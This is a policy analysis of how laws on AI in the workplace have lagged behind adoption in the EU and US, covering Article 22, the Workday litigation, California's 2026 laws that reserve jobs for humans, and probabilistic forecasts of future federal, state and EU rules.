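In 1978, France banned decisions based solely on automated profiles of a person's behaviour, nearly four decades before Unilever's video interviews. A 1995 EU directive extended similar protection to every member state. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless they explicitly consent, a contract makes such decisions necessary, or national law permits them. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand a human review.

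The word "solely" left the same gap as in California, and courts took years to narrow it. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court held that Uber had dismissed some drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was barely more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an employer that relies heavily on a vendor's hiring score may come under Article 22. These rulings came about five years after the GDPR took effect, a delay comparable to those with biometric clocks.

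The Uber drivers had found out how the company treated them by requesting their own data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study of the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to amend several digital laws. The study concludes that the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Among other changes, companies could refuse requests they judge abusive because the person wants the data for another purpose, such as a labor dispute.

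The AI Act differs in regulating the system as well as the decision. Its high-risk list includes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and assigning tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. But the act's ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025, well before California's AB 1883.

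The Platform Work Directive is stricter than either law. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive as the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties, although the GDPR already entitled people to information about the logic behind solely automated decisions. The Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, and only four countries had put it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, five years later.

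The directive does not protect a warehouse worker with an ordinary contract. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI, and that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They want a general law to close these gaps, including by requiring employers to assess risks before they install a system. In an OECD experiment they cite, three German firms that consulted workers kept their productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to generalize from, but the result is evidence against the claim that consultation must slow innovation.

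The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act. It opened a second round of consultation with unions and employers in July 2026, and Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. On 1 December the Commission still had not published it, and 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers' unions. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives the new date as 15 December and reports that unions were already asking for a rewrite. Once the proposal is published, Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text.

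### The American lags so far

The table counts from first commercial use in 2014 to 2016. It leaves out the older discrimination statutes.

| Rule | Passed or approved | Binding on employers | Years from first use to passage | Years from first use to binding date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois video interview act | August 2019 | January 2020 | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | December 2021 | July 2023 (enforced) | 5–7 | 7–9 |
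| Colorado's first act | May 2024 | never | 8–10 | never |
| Illinois HB 3773 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 8–10 | 10–12 |
| California civil rights rules | June 2025 | October 2025 | 9–11 | 9–11 |
| California privacy rules | September 2025 | January 2027 | 9–11 | 11–13 |
| Colorado's second act | May 2026 | January 2027 | 10–12 | 11–13 |
| Connecticut's act | June 2026 | October 2026 and October 2027 | 10–12 | 10–13 |
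| California SB 947 | September 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | 10–12 | 11–13 or more |
| Federal limit aimed at AI | none by 2026 | none | at least 10 | at least 10 |

For workplace AI, notice requirements came before stricter limits, as one would expect, though lie detectors and telephones did not follow that order. The Illinois video act took 3 to 5 years, compared with a median of 20.5 years for the older technologies, but it covers one kind of interview and has no penalty. HB 3773, the first state statute against discriminatory AI at work to take effect, took 10 to 12 years to become binding, which is close to the figures for email monitoring and GPS and about half the median.

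States have acted quickly, but their rules cover few workers so far. By early December 2026, employees in most states had no rule written for AI at work, and Colorado's act and California's privacy rules were still weeks from taking effect.

### The accord and the attempts at preemption

The federal government's main step in 2026 was voluntary. On September 29 President Trump announced an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, independent auditors and regular meetings to set standards, and Trump called the deal "morally binding". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord's text does not specify who will carry out the outside evaluations.

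The accord covers how companies build models and does not change employers' legal duties. Many employers have few controls of their own. In 2026, the law firm Littler Mendelson surveyed more than 300 American executives, lawyers and human resources staff. Of these, 55 percent said their organization had a formal process for approving AI tools, and 45 percent said it had procedures for vetting outside vendors.

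Congress has come closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing an AI law to protect workers. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he criticized Colorado's act by name, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a bill to preempt them. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the administration's direct means of pressure were lawsuits and federal funding. The Justice Department's intervention in the xAI case fits that strategy. Colorado's legislature repealed the act before a court ruled on whether it was lawful.

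No preemption bill had become law by the start of December 2026. If one passes, its wording will determine which state and local laws survive. The House's 2025 version spared laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems without AI. General discrimination statutes would have met that test, but New York City's audit rule probably would not have. If Congress preempted state laws this way without setting a federal standard, workers in every state that has acted would again be waiting for rules on workplace AI, and the delay in adopting a national rule, counted from about 2015, would continue.

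## Which binding rules reach AI agents at work?

Most of the law that binds employers who use AI agents predates the agents. Discrimination statutes, contract law and a company's liability for what happens in its name apply whether a person or a program did the work. In 2026 California added four laws that reserve certain jobs or decisions for people, but none had taken effect by early December.

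An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with limited human direction. In law, "agent" has long meant a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so a software vendor can be an employer's legal agent even if its product only scores résumés.

### Managers, replacements and tools

Employers use AI agents in three roles. An agent can manage workers, for instance by finding candidates, rejecting them or assigning shifts. It can replace a worker, as when it answers customers and issues refunds. Or a worker can use it as a tool, as when an accountant has it match invoices to payments. One product can fill all three roles, so the rules that apply depend on how the employer uses it.

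Regular commercial use of AI agents began in 2024 or 2025 in customer service, recruiting and office work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which the company equated to the work of 700 people. LinkedIn began offering recruiters an agent that searches for candidates in October 2024. Office workers could get general-purpose agents that operate a web browser from early 2025.

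Whether agents are in common use depends heavily on the definition. In 2025, 88 percent of organizations worldwide used some form of AI, according to a Stanford report cited in the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). McKinsey's 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 people in 105 countries found that 62 percent worked for organizations at least experimenting with agents, and 23 percent for organizations expanding their use. No more than 10 percent reported expanding use in any single business function, such as customer service or personnel. Agents had therefore passed the 10 percent threshold by 2025 if any use in a company counts, but perhaps not in any one of the three roles.

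The American figures for 2026 mostly concern AI in general rather than agents. Littler (2026) found that 68 percent of employers had a formal policy on AI use at work, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Because they expected AI to make them more efficient, 20 percent had cut hiring or were doing so, and 15 percent had cut their workforce or were doing so. The survey does not show how many jobs agents already do.

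### Mobley v. Workday

Automated-decision laws such as California's SB 947 and Colorado's 2026 act apply to an agent that manages workers just as they do to simpler software. Discrimination law applies too, and the main open question is whether the software supplier is liable along with the employer. Derek Mobley, for example, sued the supplier, Workday, but none of the employers that had rejected him.

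Mobley's argument rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency, but she let the agent theory go forward, according to midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She reasoned that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face shuts out one group more than others.

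Lin also observed that the discrimination statutes don't distinguish between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating it to a live one. That reasoning fits an AI agent better than it fits Workday's products. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. A vendor whose agent rejects people without a recruiter could not easily make that claim.

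A legal agent acts under the control of whoever it acts for, but an employer cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary decision rules, so the vendor looks more like an independent contractor than an agent. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that the law requires only a right of control, even if nobody exercises it. Employers keep that right if they can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule them.

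This answer may be too broad, since almost any customer can cancel a supplier's contract. Chang must also distinguish vendors that take part in the hiring decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. Under that distinction, a vendor whose AI agent interviews and rejects applicants would be subject to liability, but one whose agent only books interviews probably wouldn't be.

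### Who holds the evidence

In 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective, or group suit, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period the collective covers. Most rejected applicants presumably don't know that the software was involved.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and refuse a broader class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Members must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that most have no evidence of this. Workday also argues that customers choose whether to turn the features on, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers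 that had turned them on as from nearly 500 that had not.

Part of that gap in the evidence comes from the rules on what the plaintiffs may see. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused them access to Workday's own bias tests, which she held were privileged because the company's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. The privilege ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, whereas New York City's audit law makes employers publish bias audit results.

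The hearing is on March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley sued. If Workday wins its challenge to the collective, the members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), which few people would do over one rejected application.

The age claim is also at risk because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as HR Dive reported. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

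### Stronger law in California, weaker enforcement in Washington

California law gives the plaintiffs a stronger basis for their claims. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* that a business which screens applicants for an employer is directly liable for its own part in discrimination. That case involved a firm that gave medical examinations, not AI, but on June 22, 2026, Lin applied it to Workday and let the state claims proceed. Because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters, even applicants who live elsewhere can sue under the state's law. Workday replied that the claims are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

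*Raines* binds vendors in California, and it came seven to nine years after large employers began buying AI hiring tools. There is no comparable federal rule yet. Lin's orders decide only whether claims may go forward, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

Federal agencies have meanwhile reduced their oversight. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took its AI hiring guidance off its website in January 2025, and that September it told staff to close every investigation of disparate impact. One of the closed cases came from Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas forced drivers to skip bathroom breaks, which hurt women more. She sued the commission and lost in November 2025, when a judge suggested that she sue Amazon herself.

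None of this restarts the regulatory lag, since the statutes remain in force. Chang argues that the agent theory also survives, because it rests on the statute's text and the common law. But enforcement now depends on private plaintiffs, who need evidence that Workday and its customers hold.

### When an agent makes a deal or a mistake

Contract law had rules that could apply to AI agents about 25 years before those agents arrived. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which it defines as programs that act on their own, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". Under the Act, two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it. A federal statute of 2000 also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, provided the law attributes the agents' actions to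 the party that would be bound.

If a supermarket's agent orders 10,000 cases of soup when the supermarket needed 1,000, the supermarket probably has to pay, unless the supplier should have recognized the mistake. The uniform act lets a person undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the program offered no chance to correct it, but it doesn't give the same right to a company whose own agent made the error.

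By the same reasoning, an agent's job offer would be the employer's own offer. This gives applicants limited protection, because most American employers may dismiss people at will and so can usually hire someone and then let them go.

Companies also answer for what their agents tell customers. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary principle that a business is responsible for the means it uses to deal with the public.

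An employer is similarly liable for mistakes a worker makes on the job while using an agent. These rules divide losses between the company and outsiders, and they don't stop the company from firing an accountant who trusted the agent. If the agent works through the accountant's company account, its log also records in detail what she asked for and when. Federal law lets the employer read that log, as it does staff email.

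### Work that California reserves for people

Until recently, states had little reason to require that an employee be human. California started at its community colleges, with laws in 2024 and 2025, and passed four broader measures in 2026.

| Law | Approved in 2026 | What it reserves for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB 2148 | June 30 | Jobs as public school employees, and work as contractors in public schools |
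| SB 928 | August 27 | Faculty jobs at California State University, including librarians, counselors and coaches, and the role of instructor of record for each course |
| AB 1609 | September 28 | Answering customers of large businesses who ask for a person, within 15 minutes |
| AB 1979 | September 30 | Clinical decisions, which remain with licensed professionals |

SB 928 followed a $16.9 million contract, announced in February 2025, to give the university's students, faculty and staff a version of ChatGPT. The bill's author, Senator Sabrina Cervantes, complained that the university had not obtained the faculty's consent. Nobody registered opposition with the Assembly's higher education committee, and the bill passed 37 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 0 in the Assembly. The bill left the university's plans intact because its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), expressly allows staff to use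 AI tools. While the bill was pending, the university extended the ChatGPT contract for three years at $13 million a year. The university could comply with the law and still put one professor in charge of a very large course in which software does most of the tutoring.

The version of AB 2148 that legislators heard on April 8 would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring educators to use educational technology, and from disciplining or dismissing them based on AI-generated information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026). Small school districts objected that they could not function if staff could refuse to use grading and attendance systems. By April 13, only the bill's definition of an employee or contractor as a natural person remained.

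That definition is oddly broad. Read literally, it would bar both a catering company and an AI tutor from working in a school, because neither is a natural person. The California Assembly's *AB 2148* (2026) states the legislature's narrower aim, that pupils should deal with people and not AI. A school that buys tutoring software as a product may not have hired a contractor.

AB 1609 covered a practice companies already had, and they negotiated its terms. Its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed a five-minute wait, lobbyists asked for up to an hour, and they settled on 15 minutes, GovTech reported. The April version of *AB 1609* (California Assembly, 2026) applied to businesses with annual revenue above $500 million and required only a good-faith effort during business hours. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $10,000. The Communications Workers of America, which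 had campaigned for the telephone monitoring bills three decades earlier, sponsored the law.

A rule that lets customers ask for a human protects customers more reliably than jobs. If a retailer receives 10,000 queries a day and each takes a person ten minutes, answering them all takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly 240 people working seven hours each. If an AI agent answers first and 5 percent of customers ask for a human, the retailer needs about 12 people, plus some spare capacity to keep waits short.

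Legislators also weakened AB 1979 before passing it. The April version would have forbidden any clinical decision based solely on the output of decision-support software (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). The July version required health facilities only to take "reasonable steps" so that professionals could still exercise independent judgment, according to a later analysis by the Board. A hospital whose nurse accepted every recommendation without thinking would have violated the April version, but it could comply with the July version by making sure that she was able to disagree. The California Federation of Labor Unions describes the signed act as keeping professionals, not AI, as the decision-makers.

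These bills fit the pattern of the microchip bans, which legislatures passed easily while no employer had anything to lose. The provisions that survived without opposition reserved jobs that no school or university had given to an AI. Legislators removed or softened the provisions that would have changed how employers already used software.

### Laws that name the agents

California's laws define the human agent rather than the AI agent. AB 1609 defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person, and its definition of AI covers systems that vary in their "level of autonomy", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609*. An AI agent therefore counts as AI but not as the customer service agent a customer has asked for.

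A separate California bill, SB 1159, does name "autonomous agents". According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would exclude them, along with robots and other AI systems, from the definition of "person" in laws on public records, open meetings and political disclosure. The legislature sent it to Governor Newsom on August 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It addresses software that floods a public body with requests or comments, and it would not change anyone's rights at work.

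### The lags so far

Some technology-neutral laws predate AI agents, so the lag is negative in several cases. The table measures each lag from the best available date for the use that the rule addresses.

| Rule | Clock starts | Years to passage | Years to binding date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII, for agents that hire (1964) | 2024 | rule came first | rule came first |
| Electronic-agent statutes (1999–2000) | 2024 | rule came first | rule came first |
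| AB 2148, schools | no known use | rule probably came first | rule probably came first |
| SB 928, university faculty | February 2025, ChatGPT contract | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| AB 1609, customer service | February 2024, Klarna's announcement | 2.6 | at least 2.8 |
| Federal appeals ruling on hiring vendors as legal agents | 2014–16, AI hiring tools | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| Federal limit aimed at AI agents at work | 2024 | at least 2 | at least 2 |

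AB 1979 has no row because software has advised clinicians for decades, and no single year marks when that software began to act as an agent.

The 1.6-year lag for SB 928 is counted from a contract for tools, so it measures how quickly legislators reacted to a threat. Maryland's 13-month lag on social media passwords is similar because it is counted from publicity. The 2.6 years for AB 1609 come closer to a true lag, because companies were already using AI in place of service staff. Both California lags are shorter than any state lag for the six older technologies, but the laws cover a few occupations in one state. An employer outside those fields may still replace a worker with an AI agent, as long as it complies with the worker's contract and general dismissal law.

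## What forecast do the historical lags support?

The historical lags support a fairly confident forecast for Congress and a much less certain one for the states. A federal statute restricting automated dismissal has roughly a 5 percent chance of passing by the end of 2031. But a forecast made from the lags in 2015 would have put the first state rule on AI hiring tools around 2036, and Illinois passed one in 2019.

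### Predicting from similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts from how similar past cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this in 1979 as taking an outside view. A planner picks a class of comparable projects, looks at how their results varied and places her own project within that spread. She then adjusts her estimate only for evidence that sets her project apart. Planners who instead take the inside view, working through the steps of their own project, usually end up too optimistic.

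Most of the evidence that reference class forecasting helps comes from construction budgets. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg applied the method to large public works, and Britain made it mandatory for estimating the cost of new government-sponsored transport projects. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that the method mostly improved forecasts, with exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that it improved on the original cost estimates for 420 public buildings in Turkey. In Iceland, though, Fridgeirsson saw no clear reason for the road authority to switch, because its estimates were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones.

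Forecasts of political events are closer to forecasts of legislation. Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers in four tournaments sponsored by the US government answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The organizers gave a random subset of them up to an hour of training in probability, including the use of base rates. The trained volunteers scored 6 to 12 percent better than the others. In the last tournament, they reported which principles they had used, and comparison with similar cases was the one most clearly linked to accuracy. That link may not be causal, since better forecasters may simply prefer the technique.

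Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Cantarelli and colleagues explain that a broad class contains many cases that vary widely, while a narrow one contains cases that resemble the new one but are too few to be reliable. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised trying several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought.

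### A forecast made in 2015

A forecaster in mid-2015, about when large employers began buying AI hiring tools, could have calculated a median state lag of 20.5 years, because all six older technologies already had a state limit. The median national lag was 57 years. The only local limit in the case histories was San Francisco's ordinance on drug tests, which came two years before the first state statutes.

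| Rule on AI hiring tools | Forecast from first commercial use | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state rule | about 2036 | Illinois, August 2019 |
| First local rule | about 2034 | New York City, December 2021 |
| First national limit | about 2072 | none by December 2026 |

The state forecast was about 16 years too late, and it put the states and cities in the wrong order. The 16-year error is measured against Illinois's 2019 act, which is weak. Measured against the state's 2024 law on discriminatory AI at work, the error is about 12 years. The national forecast has been right so far, but it would take decades to prove it wrong.

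Two other choices would have worked better. One was to use only the four technologies that employers adopted after 1970, which have a median state lag of 11.5 years. That would have put the first state rule in 2027. A forecaster in 2015 could have defended this choice by arguing that telephones and lie detectors belonged to another era, though it is easier to defend now.

Counting from common use works even better. The median state limit on the older technologies came zero to three years after the technology became common. AI hiring tools reached a tenth of large employers between 2016 and 2022, so this method predicts a date between 2016 and 2025, a range that includes both Illinois laws. But a forecaster in 2015 would first have had to predict how fast employers would adopt the tools.

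### From a rate to a probability

A median lag says nothing about how surprised to be when a law comes early. For that, a forecaster needs the chance that a rule arrives by a given date. If k rules arrived over T technology-years, the chance of at least one more within the next t years is

1 − (T/(T+t))^k

Congress has set two limits in 300 technology-years. The chance that it limits one further technology in the next five years is 1 − (300/305)², or 3.3 percent.

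Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derive the formula in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* to fix a flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). When the rule is applied to a period of time, the result depends on the unit used to divide that period into trials, and it should not. For example, if a region has had no earthquake for ten years, treating the decade as one trial gives a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten one-year trials gives 48 percent.

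Sevilla and Erdil therefore assume that events arrive at an unknown but constant rate. They start from a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, that is the same whether the rate is measured per month or per year. They then weight each possible rate by how plausible it is given the data, and averaging over the rates gives the formula. The formula doesn't work when no events have happened yet, so they use 1 − T/(T+t) instead, which gives 50 percent for the earthquake.

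Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one to k when the observation period starts on a fixed date rather than with the first event. Technology-years start with an employer's first purchase, so this adjustment applies to the older technologies and raises the chance for Congress from 3.3 to 4.8 percent. They admit that the extra event makes forecasts aggressive, so the figures below exclude it unless noted.

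Under the formula, Illinois's 2019 act is less surprising than the 2036 date suggests. Based on six state limits in 188 technology-years, the 2015 forecaster would have given a state rule a 12 percent chance of arriving within four years and a 24 percent chance within nine. Using only the four newer technologies raises those figures to 20 and 39 percent. Based on two limits from Congress in the 256 technology-years up to 2015, the forecaster would have given a national limit an 8 percent chance of arriving by now.

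The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the forecast. It implies that a law is as likely for a new technology as for one that employers have used for 50 years, and as likely in 2026 as in 1968. Both national limits date from 1988 or earlier, so the real rate has probably changed.

### Can six technologies predict anything?

Based on only two national limits, the yearly rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. Over five years, the chance would be between 0.5 and 11 percent. That range is too wide for a precise forecast, but a federal limit is unlikely even at the top of it.

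The cases also aren't independent. Connecticut's 1998 notice law ended the state lag for both telephones and email, and California's law on tracking devices dates from the same year. Treating telephones and email as a single technology leaves five state limits, and the rate becomes 2.9 percent a year with the telephone's dates or 5.2 percent with email's. Because of this overlap, the six cases hold less information than six independent ones would, so the true uncertainty is wider than the formula implies, though the overlap doesn't bias the forecast up or down.

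An analyst could also choose dates to get a preferred answer. Dating the lie detector from 1954 instead of 1931 cuts the median state lag to 11.5 years and moves the 2015 forecast for Illinois from 2036 to 2027. An analyst can guard against this by fixing the dates before calculating anything and then publishing the results under the alternative dates. The choice hardly matters for Congress, because the national rate barely changes within the date ranges.

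A better objection is that adoption is now faster. AI hiring tools reached a tenth of large employers within eight years of first use, while lie detectors took at least 34. New technologies now reach more workers sooner, so pressure for a law should build sooner. The 2015 test supports this for states, where the common-use clock did best. It doesn't hold for Congress. Drug testing also spread through large companies within a few years, but after more than four decades there is still no general federal limit on it.

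Legislators also pay far more attention to AI than they ever did to time clocks. But attention leads to bills more reliably than to laws, as the long run of failed lie detector and monitoring bills showed. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the states, where employment was an early and popular subject for AI bills but few became law. It suggests the 2026 acts in Colorado and Connecticut may be a turning point. That justifies raising the forecast somewhat for the states and very little for Congress.

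Preemption could push the other way, by cancelling state rules or stopping new ones. President Trump's December 2025 order cannot do this alone, but Congress could. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt since the order. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, described in Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the draft would bar state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but would let states keep regulating how employers use them. The law firm expects existing state employment rules to survive if Congress passes the draft as written.

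The Institute for Law & AI thought the most likely outcome of the preemption debate was no legislation. In spring 2026, the Manifold prediction market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* put the chance of a preemption law, even a narrow one, at 24 percent. Four weeks before that deadline, Congress had not passed one. A law that overrode state rules on workplace AI is therefore a real risk to any forecast about the states, but not the main one.

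### Four questions with fixed terms

Each question below has two closing dates, December 31, 2031 and December 31, 2036, so that readers can later agree on whether the forecasts came true.

| Question | Resolves yes if | Does not count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal limit on automated dismissal | An act of Congress forbids private employers to dismiss workers solely on an automated system's output, or requires human review or a similar safeguard | Notice rules, executive orders, agency guidance, laws for federal staff only |
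| Ten states with use restrictions | Ten states have in force a statute or regulation that names AI or automated decisions, covers private employers generally, and forbids a use or sets a condition beyond notice | Notice and reporting rules, city laws, general discrimination law |
| EU directive on algorithmic management | At least 14 of the 27 member states have in force national laws carrying out an EU directive on algorithmic management that covers ordinary employees | The Platform Work Directive, the AI Act, a deadline that has passed without national laws |
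| Rule that names AI agents in employment | A US state, Congress, a federal agency or the EU adopts, after December 5, 2026, a binding rule for private employers whose text uses "AI agent", "autonomous agent" or an equivalent defined term | General definitions of AI that happen to include agents |

### Congress and automated dismissal

The next table applies the formula to several reference classes. The last two columns give the chance of a new federal limit by each date.

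| Reference class | National limits | Technology-years | By 2031 | By 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six older technologies | 2 | 300 | 3% | 6% |
| The same, with Sevilla and Erdil's extra event | 3 | 300 | 5% | 9% |
| With microchips, passwords and genetic testing added | 3 | 357 | 4% | 8% |
| Counted from common use | 1 | 110 | 4% | 8% |
| Only the years since the 1988 lie detector act | 0 | 152 | 3% | 6% |
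| High-frequency trading and computer hacking | 2 | 32 | 25% | 42% |

The last row uses two of the lags in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, taken as 12 and 20 years. Its chances are much higher because both technologies ended up regulated, and a class with no censored cases will always make laws look quick and certain. The high-frequency trading rules also came from an agency that already had power over stock markets, whereas a limit on automated dismissal needs a new statute. The other five rows agree closely, which is a reason to trust them by Kahneman's test, although they share most of their data.

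The question is also narrower than the reference classes, because Congress could restrict AI in hiring or monitoring and leave dismissal alone. That is one reason for a lower figure. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is another, since its only provision close to dismissal would make employers disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, and a notice rule would not count. No large group of employers is asking for a limit, and their support seems to matter, judging by the earlier bills. President Trump, who opposes heavy state regulation of AI, can veto bills until January 2029.

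Some evidence supports a higher probability of a federal rule on dismissal by AI. Congress could copy California's SB 947, which Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, describes as the first ban in the country on firing decisions made by AI alone. Democrats gained ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Negotiators could add a clause on dismissal to a broad federal AI law, much as the 1968 wiretap act limited employers almost incidentally.

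Together these adjustments leave the estimate slightly above the base rate, at about 5 percent by the end of 2031 and 12 percent by the end of 2036. The pace of earlier bills suggests a similar timeline. Lie detector bills began to appear in every Congress in 1973, and the act passed 15 years later, in 1988. The same interval from the introduction of the Stop Spying Bosses Act in 2023 would end in 2038.

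### Ten states

The state column of the hazard table estimates when the first state will act. One already has, so the question now is how fast such laws will spread.

LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* (2026) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois and Texas as states with laws on AI discrimination at work or on notice of its use. Under the terms above, all but Connecticut should qualify by January 1, 2027. Connecticut's act mostly requires disclosure, and its clause on discrimination claims removes a defence but doesn't restrict any use of AI. Texas barely qualifies, because its law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI with the intent to discriminate, which was already illegal.

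So six more states would have to act. The formula can be extended to several events, still assuming an unknown but constant rate. The table shows the chance that six more states will act if these rules spread as other workplace laws have.

| Law whose spread serves as the model | Further states after the first | By 2031 | By 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI use restrictions since Colorado's 2024 act | 3 in 2.6 years | 45% | 78% |
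| Warehouse quotas | 5 in 4.5 years | 44% | 83% |
| Limits on lie detectors | 21 in 29 years | 17% | 69% |
| Bans on required microchips | 13 in 20 years | 13% | 59% |
| Notice of electronic monitoring | 2 in 28 years | under 1% | under 1% |

The reference classes give different forecasts here, so the choice between them matters. The two with the shortest lags are based on very few states and very short periods. Laws requiring notice of email monitoring are a poor model because unions and legislators have pushed for AI rules much harder in the past two years than they pushed for those laws in the past 28.

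The laws are moving away from restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes states turning from bias audits to transparency, and MultiState notes that no other jurisdiction has copied New York City's audit law. A New York State bill that went to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2026 would only require large employers to report how AI has changed their workforce. Even notice rules can stall. Illinois withdrew draft regulations on what employers must tell workers about AI on June 2, 2026, less than three weeks after proposing them, according to Epstein Becker Green.

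On the other hand, the terms are easy to meet. A clause against discriminatory AI is enough, and legislators can add one to a discrimination statute that employers already accept. California's unions can also now take a successful bill to other state capitals. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, calls the state's new protections some of the only ones in the country, so most states still have room to act. DellaVigna and Kim find that laws now spread mainly between states under the same party, which suggests that Democratic states will move first. There are enough Democratic states to reach ten, but it probably won't happen quickly.

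A fair estimate is 30 percent by the end of 2031 and 60 percent by the end of 2036, after allowing a few points for preemption. The estimate would change a great deal if a state counted only when its law required human review of individual decisions. Only California and Colorado would then qualify, and eight more states would have to follow. The chance of that by 2031 is 25 percent at the pace of warehouse quota laws and 4 percent at the pace of lie detector limits.

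### The EU, by base rate and by procedure

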